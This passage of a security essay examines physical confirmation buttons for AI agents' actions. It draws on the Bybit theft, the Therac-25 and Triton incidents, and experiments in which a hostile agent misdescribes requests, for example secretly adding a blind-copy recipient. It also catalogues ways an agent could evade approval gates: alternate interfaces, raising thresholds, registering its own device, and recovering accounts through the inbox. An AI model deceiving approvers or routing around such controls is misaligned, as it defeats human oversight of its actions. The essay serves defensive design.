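The victim was Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. The FBI (2025) held North Korea responsible for the theft on or about 21 February. According to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, major news reports called it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. No AI agent appears in the reports of the theft. A compromised website controlled what people read before they pressed the button, as a hostile agent could do in an approval system.

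Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, which is meant to be isolated from everyday systems. The wallet was a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, and it used software called Safe{Wallet}. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the contract carried out a transaction only if at least three authorized people had signed it. The signers read each proposed transaction on Safe's website and signed it with a hardware wallet, a small device that holds the signer's key.

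The attackers first compromised the laptop of a developer at Safe and used its active login tokens for Amazon's cloud service to get around multi-factor authentication, according to Safe's preliminary findings, as reported in CryptoSlate's *Safe's internal investigation reveals developer's laptop breach led to Bybit hack*. Working during the developer's normal hours helped them go undetected, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. They then used this access to change the code that Safe's website ran in users' browsers. The altered code targeted Bybit's wallets and behaved normally for other customers.

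On the day of the theft, Bybit's staff were making a routine transfer from the cold wallet to one in more regular use. Rivas and colleagues worked out from the altered code that the website displayed the intended transfer but sent a different transaction to the signer's hardware wallet. Once the person had signed, the website restored the original details, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer.

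The transaction they signed replaced the program that ran the cold wallet with one the attackers controlled. It moved no money itself, but the attackers then emptied the wallet.

Two minutes after the attack, the malicious code was gone from Safe's servers. The forensic firm Sygnia used copies in Chrome's cache to confirm what the code had done (Sikder, 2025, *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*). A second firm, Verichains, independently reached the same conclusions. DL News reported both investigations.

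Bybit announced that the investigators had found no sign of a compromise in its infrastructure. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation said that outside researchers had found no vulnerabilities in Safe's smart contracts or in the source code of its website. Both statements can be true, because the attackers altered the copy of the website that Bybit's staff received, and the smart contract correctly carried out a transaction with three valid signatures.

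Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was the last to sign. In a livestream two hours after the theft, he said he had checked that the web address was Safe's and had seen the correct details on the page. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that he also said he had not verified the transaction on his Ledger hardware wallet's screen before signing. Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster* reports that he said only that he had not fully verified it.

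### Blind signing

Blind signing means approving data on a device that does not show what the data will do in readable form. It is a common problem with hardware wallets, so Zhou might have learned little from his Ledger even if he had studied it.

Some hardware wallets support EIP-712, a standard that divides a message into labeled fields. Rivas and colleagues used it to compare an ordinary transaction with the malicious one. The two looked slightly different, but their instructions appeared as long strings of encoded data. EIP-712 doesn't specify how to decode instructions nested inside a message, so the device could display the strings but not what they meant.

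The most important difference was in the operation type field, which contained a 1 where an ordinary transfer has a 0. The 1 made the cold wallet run another program's code with the wallet's own authority. A careful signer who noticed the 1 might still have approved, because Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of the same type on 14 January.

The attackers had also disguised their instruction as a transfer of zero tokens. A device that showed only the European rule's two details, the amount and the payee, might have displayed that harmless-looking transfer while the signature gave away control of the whole wallet.

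In the Bybit attack, the separate button worked as designed. The signers pressed the buttons themselves, so the attackers did not need to imitate a press with software or extract the keys. The binding also worked, since each signature was valid only for the transaction the attackers wanted. Requiring three signers added little protection because all three relied on the same website. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident When Research Meets Reality* concludes more generally that wallets requiring several signatures are not secure if attackers can deceive the signers.

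The case also explains why Breckenridge and colleagues rated Ledger devices strong only with a purpose-built app. A screen that the computer cannot control is of little use for approving a transaction unless the device can translate the transaction into terms a person understands.

*Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes the extra checks that blind signing requires for each transaction. The signer must check the encoded data against the intended action on her main computer, compare the hash there with the one on her hardware wallet, and then check the hash and the decoded data again on a second computer. The company considers this secure in theory but an impossible burden in practice. It recommends EIP-7730, a standard through which developers describe their transactions so that wallets can display them readably. The signer then depends on the accuracy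 of the developer's description, so an attacker might want to change that file too.

Rivas and colleagues propose simplifying transactions so that there is less to explain. Bybit could have used a smart contract that made only the kinds of transfer it needed and could not run arbitrary code. Its messages would have been simple enough to display in full, and the attackers' instruction would have been impossible. They also suggest an internal service that checks every transaction against company policy. Both measures are more dependable than asking people to look harder at encoded data, because they would still work when a signer is tired or in a hurry.

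### How much an accurate description helps

The Bybit theft shows that a false description can make physical confirmation buttons ineffective, but one theft is not enough to measure how much an accurate description would help. Kodathala and colleagues measured this in simulations and with language models. They tested no human subjects, so their figures do not estimate how often people would notice an attack.

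In one gateway, trusted code writes the approval card from Δ, the stored request that will run. The card shows every value in quotation marks with its type, so that a number and text can't look alike. It also marks invisible characters, which an attacker could use to push part of a request off the screen. Its title lists every recipient, and the agent's explanation appears in a collapsed box labeled untrusted.

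The simulations used 609 combinations of a user's task and a planted instruction from the AgentDojo benchmark. The hostile agent requested the planted action while claiming to perform the user's task. One simulated approver compared the request with the task, while another believed the agent's words whenever the screen showed them. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Simulated approver | Agent writes the description | Trusted card with the agent's explanation | Trusted card without it |
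|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the request with the task | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Believes the agent's text | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

The trusted card stopped almost every attack when the approver made the comparison. The remaining 0.03 were actions that the policy allowed without asking, such as fetching a web page. The researchers acknowledge that this approver is better than any person, because it compares the whole card with a perfect version of what the task requires. In the second row, where the proof's first assumption fails, the approver ignored the card in favor of the agent's explanation, so an accurate card gave no protection.

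Showing only part of the request also lets more attacks succeed. With a simulated approver that sometimes misses details and an agent that described its actions honestly, attacks succeeded 20% of the time when the card showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% for the full card. The short version left out details such as an additional email recipient.

The researchers then replaced the simulated approvers with 15 language models from nine vendors. The models saw the user's original request and judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless actions. They caught 30% of the attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the trusted card. Every model did better with the card, and the worst caught 90%.

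In one attack, a user asked for a report to be emailed to a manager, and the agent secretly added a blind copy to an outside address. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description, which mentioned only the manager, but all 15 refused when the card listed both addresses. The approvals were unavoidable, since a false description can hide every sign of an attack. The card did worst on plausible substitutions, such as an account number with two digits swapped or a web domain that resembled the right one, where the models caught 88% of cases.

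The trusted card also made the models refuse 16% of the harmless actions, although they had refused none when they read the agent's description. The test materials caused most of these refusals, because they contained placeholder text instead of real messages and the card displayed it. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the models gave the placeholder as a reason, often objecting that the agent was about to send a placeholder instead of the requested report. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

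The placeholder does not explain the improvement in catching attacks. Even if every attack refusal that mentioned it were counted as a miss, the models would still have caught 92% of attacks with the card. But real requests may contain other details that look odd to an approver, so the 2% figure could be too low for everyday use.

Removing the agent's explanation from the card changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any language model. The models apparently relied on the trusted fields when these were available, unlike the simulated approver that believed the agent. The experiments cannot show whether a busy finance manager would act more like the models or the simulated approver.

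### What the second device added

The phone itself made no measurable difference in these experiments. Kodathala and colleagues tested their full design and the simpler on-host version, which shows the same trusted card without a second device, using scripted attacks and simulated approvers. The two versions produced identical results in 137 of 140 combinations and in all of the AgentDojo tests.

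All three differences involved the "allow similar" option, which the on-host version did not offer, so they did not come from the phone. On these results alone, a company would have no reason to buy a second device. It would do better to write accurate approval cards and bind each approval to the stored request.

The researchers acknowledge that their experiments compromised the agent but never the host's display. The card on the host was therefore always accurate, and a card on a phone could not have been more accurate. So the experiments are not evidence against using a separate device where malware or the agent may have taken over the host, which is the case the device is meant for.

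The on-host version also lacks the phone's signed receipt, a benefit that attack success rates don't measure. Kodathala and colleagues conclude that a second device is worthwhile when the host may be compromised or when someone may later need proof of the approval. They don't consider it a substitute for binding or for a card that people can read.

The proof by Breckenridge and colleagues covers a compromised host, but not how the service should describe an action or whether the person reads the description. It therefore supports having a second device but doesn't show how well people would use it.

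To measure how often people notice a mismatch, researchers would need to show them one payment on a compromised computer and the true one on a separate device. The Bybit theft came close to such a test, but the devices' screens were hard to read, and Zhou said he approved the transaction without checking the screen on his.

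## Hard-wired controls in medical machines, industrial plants and nuclear weapons

The case for physical confirmation draws on safety engineering. Designers of dangerous machines have long backed up software with keys, switches and circuits that should work even when the software is wrong. Many of these devices do a different job from the button on the finance manager's desk, so the accidents and attacks that made them famous only partly support the argument.

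### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. It could treat a patient with electrons directly, or fire the electrons at a target to produce X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the target and filter into place. If the machine fired at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient got a massive overdose.

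The earlier Therac-20 had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which stop a machine from operating unless some condition is met, to prevent radiation overdoses. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documented six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, from 11 installed machines.

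One of them happened in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor back and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a change an operator made in that time. The screen showed "beam ready", so she turned on the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. She pressed "P" to proceed, as operators usually did after a pause.

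The operator's patient was supposed to receive 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He was getting up to find help when she pressed "P", and he felt another shock in his arm. He died of complications five months later.

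The Therac-20 contained the same bug that killed patients in Texas. Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiation center, noticed that his machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it. The students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain corrections triggered the bug, but it was only a nuisance because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

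A second bug caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The software used a one-byte counter to decide whether to check the turntable's position, and it skipped the check on every 256th pass, when the counter rolled over to zero. If an operator pressed "set" at that moment, the machine could deliver the full beam with no target in place. The fix for the Texas bug did not address this one, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe. AECL then added a circuit to stop the beam after a single dangerous pulse, an independent sensor for the turntable, and a hardware interlock. The strongest reason for having these safeguards is that they protect against bugs nobody has found yet.

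Leveson and Turner warn against blaming a single cause. AECL had poor procedures for following up accident reports and apparently poor software practices. Even so, the comparison between the two machines is about the closest thing we have from accident history to a controlled test of hardware interlocks.

The comparison between the Therac-20 and the Therac-25, however, tests an automatic check, because the Therac-20's circuits could block the beam without anyone's approval. The Therac-25 did ask for human confirmation, through the "P" key, but this failed because, as in the Bybit theft, people pressed keys after reading false information on a screen. The unspread beam overwhelmed the sensors that measured the dose, so they gave a low reading. In Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, an operator saw "no dose" on the display and kept pressing "P" until the machine required a full reset after the fifth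 pause. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

Leveson (2017) reported in *The Therac-25* that designers of medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons still often replaced hardware interlocks with software after the accidents. Where they kept the interlocks, software often controlled them.

### The key switch at a Middle Eastern plant

In 2017, attackers installed malware called Triton (also known as Trisis or HatMan) on the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Safety controllers are computers that run separately from a plant's ordinary control system and shut down equipment when they detect a dangerous condition, such as excessive temperature or pressure. The plant used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers, which have a physical key switch. With the key in the "RUN" position, the controller is not supposed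 to accept changes to its program. An engineer turns the key to "PROGRAM" to make changes.

Dragos, a security company, reports in *TRISIS Malware* (2017) that the key was in the program position while the plant was operating. The malware needed the key in that position to install its payload, according to *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018) by ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial control security. The plant had the kind of physical control that advocates recommend for agents, but it gave no protection because the key was in the wrong position.

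While the key is in "PROGRAM", anyone who can reach the controller over the network has standing permission to change anything. In the previous section's terms, this is an approval with no binding. The person who turned the key may have had one legitimate update in mind, but the controller cannot distinguish that update from the attackers'. Approvals that cover an agent's whole session have the same weakness.

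The key had a second weakness. Chemical Facility Security News (2018) quotes an official analysis that found the malware, once installed, could run code on the controller "regardless of the key switch position". Turning the key back to "RUN" would not have locked the attackers out. This suggests the key's protection depended on the controller's own software, which the attackers had altered. The Therac-20's protective circuits were independent of the computer, so faulty software could not switch them off. Makers of confirmation devices avoid this weakness by wiring the button directly to the chip that holds the cryptographic key.

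A mistake by the attackers saved the plant. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant automatically entered a safe state. The investigation of that shutdown exposed the malware. The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarizes an indictment of one of the institute's employees, which alleges that the attackers caused two emergency shutdowns.

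The official advice afterwards was largely about keeping the physical control in the right state. ICS-CERT told operators to lock controllers in cabinets, never leave them in "PROGRAM", and set up an alarm for when the key is in that position. The FBI added formal procedures for changing key positions and regular audits of the keys. These measures take effort, which people are tempted to avoid. Dragos describes a safer network layout that requires an engineer to walk to a particular workstation to change the safety program, a drawback it considers tolerable because such changes should be rare.

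Software improvements also helped. Newer versions of the controller removed the built-in backdoor accounts and required the controller and the engineer's computer to authenticate each other.

### Independent controls in reactors

A Triconex controller contains three processor modules that run the same program and vote on each decision. If one module suffers a random fault, the other two outvote it. But if the program itself is faulty or malicious, all three will produce the same wrong answer. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or attack disables safeguards that were meant to be independent.

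The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced this problem when reactors began to use digital protection systems. A plant might have several copies of the software that shuts down the reactor, all with the same undiscovered bug. A 1993 NRC policy required plants to have a diverse backup wherever such a fault could disable a safety function. The backup must be different enough that the same fault is unlikely to disable it too, and it may perform the same function or a different one. It can be a simpler system of lower safety grade, if it is good enough for the job.

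Operators must also be able to act without the digital system. The NRC required displays and controls in the main control room that were independent of the safety system and diverse from it, so that operators could start critical safety functions by hand. The displays are important because an operator with a working switch but a false reading would be in the same position as the Therac-25 operators.

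Under the 1993 direction, these controls don't need to be hard-wired, and the NRC confirmed when it revised the policy that this still applied. One fault should not disable both systems, but a second computer with different software may meet that requirement. Reactor regulation therefore supports independence more than it supports hardware as such, though a separate circuit is one good way to achieve independence.

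The Commission approved the revision on 25 May 2023. The NRC's staff had asked for more freedom to use risk estimates when deciding how much diversity a plant needs, because a diverse backup adds cost and complexity. Under the revised text, a plant must have a diverse backup if the common-cause failure poses a significant risk, unless an assessment shows that other measures are adequate. The plant must still have independent displays and manual controls, but it can now use risk information to identify the functions they must cover. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) gives reviewers guidance on common-cause failures from latent design defects, which stay hidden until something triggers them.

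### The arithmetic of shared failures

A simple calculation shows why regulators worry about this. Suppose a company protects its payments with two safeguards: a software rule that rejects unfamiliar accounts, and the finance manager's approval. Each one misses 1 bad payment in 100. If the misses are independent, both safeguards fail together in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 case in 10,000.

Now suppose that 10% of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause. For example, the rule and the manager's screen may both take account numbers from the same supplier file, which an attacker has edited. The shared failures disable both safeguards at once, at a rate of 0.1 × 0.01. The other 90% remain independent. The combined rate is

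0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081,

or about 1 in 925. The pair is almost 11 times less reliable than the independent calculation suggested, and the shared failures account for more than 90% of the total.

| Safeguards, each failing 1 time in 100 | Share of failures with a common cause | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two | 5% | About 1 in 1,700 |
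| Two | 10% | About 1 in 925 |
| Two | 50% | About 1 in 200 |
| Three | 10%, affecting all three | About 1 in 1,000 |

Adding a third safeguard with the same shared weakness improves the rate only from 1 in 925 to about 1 in 1,000. Halving the shared failures helps much more. If the company has money for one improvement, it should give the manager's screen a separate source of account numbers rather than hire a second approver to look at the same screen.

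The calculation assumes that failures happen by chance, as when a switch wears out or someone overlooks a digit. An attacker looks for the shared weakness and exploits it deliberately. The Bybit thieves altered the one website that all three signers used, and a 10% share estimated from ordinary faults would not have indicated the risk of such an attack.

The Therac-25 also shows how misleading such numbers can be. AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, but left out software errors. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL blamed a switch, though it could not reproduce the fault, and claimed its modifications had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Leveson and Turner quote a physicist at the Yakima hospital who gave this claim as a reason for not suspecting the machine when a patient there developed burns in December 1985.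 The formula for shared failures is useful for comparing designs, but the percentages used in it are often guesses.

### Two keys for one launch

Nuclear weapons need protection from unauthorized people as well as from accidents. The best-known protection against a single rogue officer is the pair of launch keys. In US Minuteman missile launch control centers, two officers must turn their switches at the same time. The switches are too far apart for one person to turn both, so an officer who wants to launch without orders needs the other's cooperation.

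Some locks on nuclear weapons work on the same principle. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, an unofficial reference site, permissive action links prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the correct codes. They require two different codes, entered together or close together, so that no individual can arm the weapon alone.

The distance between the keys guarantees that two people are present, but it doesn't make their judgments independent, because both officers act on the same order. Both might obey a false order that passed every check. A company that requires two managers to approve large payments has the same problem if both read the agent's description of the payment. Giving each manager a separate trusted display would offer better protection, especially if one manager got the account number directly from the supplier.

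### The unique signal

Accidents pose a different problem because an electrical fault can have the same effect as a command. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers safety systems for US nuclear weapons, counted 25 "Ready/Safe" switches that operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981 because of equipment malfunction or human error. These switches were supposed to interrupt a weapon's firing lines until someone deliberately changed their setting. Bomber crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968 scattered radioactive material and led to a wider review of weapon safety. Engineers also found that damaged wiring and circuit boards could carry electricity to places it was not meant to reach.

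If a simple voltage could arm a nuclear weapon, a short circuit could arm it by accident. Designers solved this with a signal that accidents are extremely unlikely to produce. Sandia National Laboratories' *The unique signal concept for detonation safety in nuclear weapons* describes the signal's purpose as "an unambiguous communication of intent to detonate". The signal is a particular sequence of events sent from an input device to a strong link in the weapon. A strong link is a safety device that blocks the arming path until it receives the right sequence. Engineers build it to survive crashes, fires and other abnormal conditions.

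Suppose the sequence has 20 events, each one of two kinds. A random sequence would match it once in 2²⁰ tries, or about once in a million. Real faults don't produce random sequences, though. A damaged circuit may repeat the same pulse over and over, so engineers also have to avoid patterns that a fault could easily generate.

The design assumes that even a strong link will fail if conditions are bad enough. Another part that is essential for detonation, called a weak link, must therefore fail first, permanently and predictably. In a fire, the weak link should stop working before the strong link stops blocking electricity. Sandia National Laboratories also calls for several layers of protection with independent causes of failure, the same principle the NRC applies to reactors.

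An approval gate can borrow from the unique signal the idea that approval should be hard to produce by accident. A gate that treats a timeout, a missing field or a stray keypress as approval does not meet this standard. The unique signal guards against stray electricity, but not against a hostile agent that has recorded the sequence and can send it again. A confirmation device prevents this replay by using a one-time challenge.

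### Government commitments on AI and nuclear weapons

Governments have also promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the United States committed to keeping a person involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use them and called for prudence in developing military AI. The US defense authorization act signed in December 2024 states that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's decisions on nuclear use.

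These policy statements do not specify a key, a code or any other mechanism. The Lima statement covers the final decision, while the 2022 review also covers the actions that inform it. The difference matters because a leader could make the final decision alone but base it on a false warning from an AI system, much as the finance manager could approve a payment after reading a false description.

### How far the analogy goes

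The older controls guard a small number of well-defined actions, while an agent's approval gate must handle a much wider range of requests, usually under worse conditions.

| | Plants, reactors and weapons | An agent in an ordinary company |
|---|---|---|
| How often people use the control | Rarely | Possibly many times a day |
| Who uses it | Trained staff with written procedures | Often one person with other work to do |
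| Where | A guarded room or locked cabinet | A desk, a train or a kitchen table |
| What it permits | One action, defined years in advance | Anything the agent's tools can do |
| Result of doing nothing | Usually a safe state | Usually safe, but work stops |

The most serious difference may be in frequency. Therac-25 operators were trained hospital staff, but their machines stopped so often that pressing "P" to proceed became routine. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An agent that asks a finance manager for approval 40 times a day could make approving routine too.

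Doing nothing is also less attractive in an office than it appears in the table. A safety system that shuts down whenever something looks wrong gives an attacker an easy way to stop production, and Dragos considered a shutdown the most likely result of an attack on such a system. An agent that floods the manager with requests could likewise stop a company's payments, or lead the company to relax the gate.

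The analogy works best for agents' actions that, like those in the older cases, are rare, severe and easy to define in advance, such as deleting a production database or registering a new public key under the manager's name. A company could require a physical act for these without asking anyone to press a button 40 times a day. Turning a key for each deletion would burden the company less than a similar key would burden a plant that reprograms its controllers every week.

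For everyday payments, the Therac-20's automatic interlock is a better model than a launch key. The bank could refuse any transfer that exceeds a daily limit or goes to an account the company has not registered in advance, and enforce this rule on its own computers, where the agent cannot change it. The rule would work even when the manager is too busy to check payments carefully. But the Therac-20's circuits only had to monitor physical conditions in the machine. No sensor can measure whether the company owes a supplier $4,800, so a payment that satisfies all the bank's rules may still need a person to judge it.

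## How a physical channel can be broken, avoided or handed over

When a payment does need a person's judgment, the finance manager's desk device helps only if the payment can't happen without it. The device covers one route, from the agent's request through the payment service to the bank. If the agent can get the same result by another route, it can do so without anyone confirming the payment on the device.

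### Routes around the button

Most services offer several ways in, such as a website for people, an interface for programs and a console for administrators. Requiring a button press on the website does not block access through the others with a key, and such keys are common. Ganesan cites an Astrix Security analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools, which found that 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens.

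An agent with an administrator account is more dangerous because it can change the gate itself. It could raise the $1,000 threshold to $1 million or register a new public key under the manager's name. Changes to the approval rules should therefore need physical confirmation too, probably under stricter requirements than any single payment.

An action that needs no confirmation can also have the same effect as one that does. Suppose a company requires a button press before anyone deletes the production database. Deleting the disk, destroying the encryption key or closing the cloud account would also lose the data. The company has to look for every action that could cause the harm it wants to prevent, and it may well miss some.

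What a person approved can change afterwards. Sambrook and Sovio describe MCPoison, a 2025 flaw in a code editor. The editor asked the user to approve a tool's configuration once, then trusted it by name. An attacker could later replace the command inside the configuration without triggering another approval request.

The general remedy is for the service that performs the action to enforce the gate at a point every route has to pass. A bank can check each transfer just before it moves the money, whichever interface the request came through. In Ganesan's design, the service checks that the credential is current, the challenge is fresh, the signature is valid and the action is within the agent's permission. If the action needs a person's approval, the service also checks for an approval that covers exactly that action. It may leave policy decisions to the company's identity provider, but it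 always does the cryptographic checks itself. The agent's harness could run the same checks, but they wouldn't stop an agent that had escaped the harness.

The drawback is that the service has to change its software, as Breckenridge and colleagues acknowledge. If a company buys a device for everyone in its finance team, the devices will have no effect at a bank that doesn't require their signatures. A gateway that holds the bank credential is a reasonable substitute, provided the agent has no copy of the credential.

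### Files on the agent's own computer

Local files are hard to protect this way because no separate service performs the action. The operating system will overwrite a spreadsheet for any program with permission, including an agent running on the same machine. It could require a signature first, but an agent with administrator rights may be able to turn that check off.

Breckenridge and colleagues say that protecting local resources requires an isolated local service. For example, a hardware enclave (a part of the computer that the main operating system can't read or alter) could control the files and accept only changes with a signed approval. Ganesan's authenticator has the same difficulty with local resources because an edit that uses no credential never passes through it. Its log can contain only what the agent's own runtime reported about that edit.

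Few people would want to press a button for every edit a coding agent makes, so it is more practical to let the agent change a working copy freely and require confirmation when the work leaves the machine. Ganesan would require a person's approval each time an agent publishes a software package. Ganesan argues that this would have blocked Shai-Hulud, a worm that stole developers' publishing tokens in 2025 and 2026 and used them to add itself to packages its victims maintained. The argument is based on incident reports, and nobody has tested the design against the worm. For private files, a backup the agent can't reach is probably more useful than a button, because it also protects against ordinary accidents.

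### Registering and replacing a device

Whoever registers the first device controls approval from then on. If the agent registers one before the manager does, the service will check every payment against the agent's key. Attestation can't prevent this on its own, because the agent could register a genuine device that belongs to someone else.

Breckenridge and colleagues suggest that the manager could register the device from a session she opened before the agent had control of the computer, or that the device could collect biometric information and share it with the service. A company could also check her identity in person and hand her a device it has already registered.

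Account recovery can bypass the physical device. People lose devices, so services offer another way in, often a code sent by email or text. An agent that can read the inbox can report the device lost and use the code without defeating the button, so the scheme is only as secure as the inbox.

Breckenridge and colleagues found such fallbacks in push-approval apps, including texted codes and re-registration from a backup. They consider these fallbacks acceptable for signing in, where the service trusts the user and wants to avoid locking her out, but not for approving an agent's actions. They call Circle's warning about inbox access sensible but note that it leaves the work to users. An agent could still get into the inbox with a stored password or an open browser session.

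The Countersign prototype doesn't yet include a recovery method. The owner cannot copy the key, so a replacement phone needs something like a second registration, either to create a new key or to restore an encrypted copy that a trusted party has kept. The simplest precaution is to register two devices at the start. If the manager loses one, she can use the other to remove the lost device and add a replacement. If she loses both, the company can ask her to appear in person, and a waiting period with notices to her known contacts would give her time to object if an impostor is trying to register a device.

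### A flaw in security keys

In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab showed that an attacker could copy the private key from a YubiKey 5, one of the most widely used security keys. The problem, which he named EUCLEAK, was in software that Infineon supplied with its chips. The time taken by one step in making a signature varied slightly with secret values, and an attacker could detect the variation in the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

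The attack requires the device itself, a few minutes of measurements, expensive equipment and considerable skill. According to Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024), the attacker must also know which accounts to target and may need a PIN or password. An agent can't do this through software. The more realistic threat is a person who borrows the manager's key, clones it and puts it back before she notices.

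NinjaLab reports that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest level of a widely used security standard. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how a team at the security firm NCC Group reproduced the attack in two weeks with equipment it made in its own laboratory.

Yubico replaced Infineon's code with its own in firmware 5.7, released in May 2024, and new keys are not vulnerable. Older keys still are, because Yubico doesn't allow firmware updates, which it says can introduce new weaknesses. Yubico also did not run a replacement program, so a company with old keys has to buy new ones or guard the old ones carefully.

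In the public vulnerability record at GCVE (2024), the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate the attack. CISA made this assessment on the day of the public announcement, so it is weak evidence about what happened later. Yubico and Roche still advise people to use security keys, because fake websites are a much more common danger than a laboratory attack on a stolen key.

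### Fake touches on a real screen

Electromagnetic interference can make a phone's touchscreen register taps and swipes when nobody is touching it. *GhostTouch*, a 2022 paper by Wang, Mitev and colleagues, describes using this method to answer a call, unlock a phone with a swipe and enter a password. The interference worked on nine of the 12 models tested, according to a summary from TU Darmstadt, one of the universities involved.

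The attacker's equipment had to be within 40 millimeters of the screen. The researchers envisioned a phone lying face-down on a café or meeting-room table with the equipment hidden underneath. They cite a survey in which 54% of people said they often or sometimes put their phones face-down. The attack was not fully reliable, and on one phone model targeted swipes worked 62.5% of the time.

GhostTouch has no simple fix, such as a firmware update, because a touchscreen works by measuring small electrical changes and the interference produces changes of the same kind. The researchers proposed hardware and software countermeasures, but *Invisible Finger* (2024), a later paper on a similar attack, still found the weakness in almost all devices with this type of screen.

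Approval systems can reduce the risk by requiring something a fake touch can't supply, such as a fingerprint or a double press of a side button. Breckenridge and colleagues rated Ledger wallets strong because a secure chip controls the touchscreen. This keeps the computer's software away from the screen, but interference acts on the sensor before the chip receives a reading. The two papers report attacks on phones, tablets and laptops, so they don't show whether the wallets are vulnerable.

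### Suppliers and root keys

A confirmation device passes through chip suppliers, a factory and a courier before it reaches the manager's desk, and someone could tamper with it at any stage. Attestation can show that a key is in a genuine chip, but not necessarily that the screen and buttons are unaltered. On the Ledger Nano X, an ordinary microcontroller runs the screen and buttons, and the secure chip checks that microcontroller's firmware each time the device starts. This should catch altered firmware, though perhaps not a physical change to the display. Buying directly from the maker and inspecting the devices on arrival also help.

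Buying security keys from two makers offers less protection if both use the same supplier. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) reported that EUCLEAK also affected the company's iShield Key 1, because it used the same Infineon code. A company that gave one manager a YubiKey and the other an iShield to keep the two approvals independent could have had the same flaw in both keys.

EUCLEAK also threatened attestation, which lets a device prove its origin. Yubico warned that an attacker could recover an affected device's attestation key and create a counterfeit that passes as a genuine YubiKey. It suggested that organizations add a second check based on a different type of cryptography.

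Anyone who controls a manufacturer's root key can vouch for a fake device, including a dishonest employee, a thief, or possibly a government that can compel the company. A service can limit the damage by keeping a list of the public keys it has already registered. A root key stolen later would then help an attacker register new devices, but not approve payments in the name of one already registered. Countersign benefits less from such a list because its Android version relies on a new verdict from Google for every approval.

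### Owners who hand over the approval

After forty requests in one day, the manager may no longer want the agent to ask her. She could give it a copy of her key, attach a small motor to press the button, or leave the device with an assistant.

Breckenridge and colleagues treat such an owner as an adversary of the service, so they distinguish weak protection, which relies on an honest user, from strong protection, which doesn't. Under weak protection, the manager may have shared her key, so the signature doesn't show whether she or the agent approved the $4,800. She can disown a payment that went badly by blaming the agent. Under strong protection, she may still have approved without reading, but she can't credibly claim that the agent hijacked her approval. Weak protection is enough for a bank that only wants to protect customers from their own agents. A regulator that requires human oversight,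 or an employer whose staff would rather skip it, needs strong protection.

An owner can also delegate without copying a key. An account with World, the company behind the World app, can have several authenticators, each with its own key, and an existing authenticator can approve a new one. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that an owner could add one that the agent controls. Proofs from the different authenticators look alike, so a service that checks only the proof can't tell which one was used. World offers an additional signature from a genuine app on a genuine phone, but services don't have to require it.

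Even if a key can't leave its device, the owner can lend the device to someone else. If she also gives her assistant the PIN, the assistant's approvals will look like hers. The researchers say that only a biometric check at every approval would prevent this.

The motor is outside their model, which assumes that agents cannot physically interact with devices. They accept that a determined owner could install sensors and actuators, but consider this a significant barrier. They also argue that responsibility would be clearer, because nobody would believe that the agent set up the machinery without the owner's knowledge. The second reason seems better, since pressing a button is easy for a machine, though a fingerprint requirement would make it harder. Companies that let agents operate robots should also check what the robots can reach.

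### Agents that hire people

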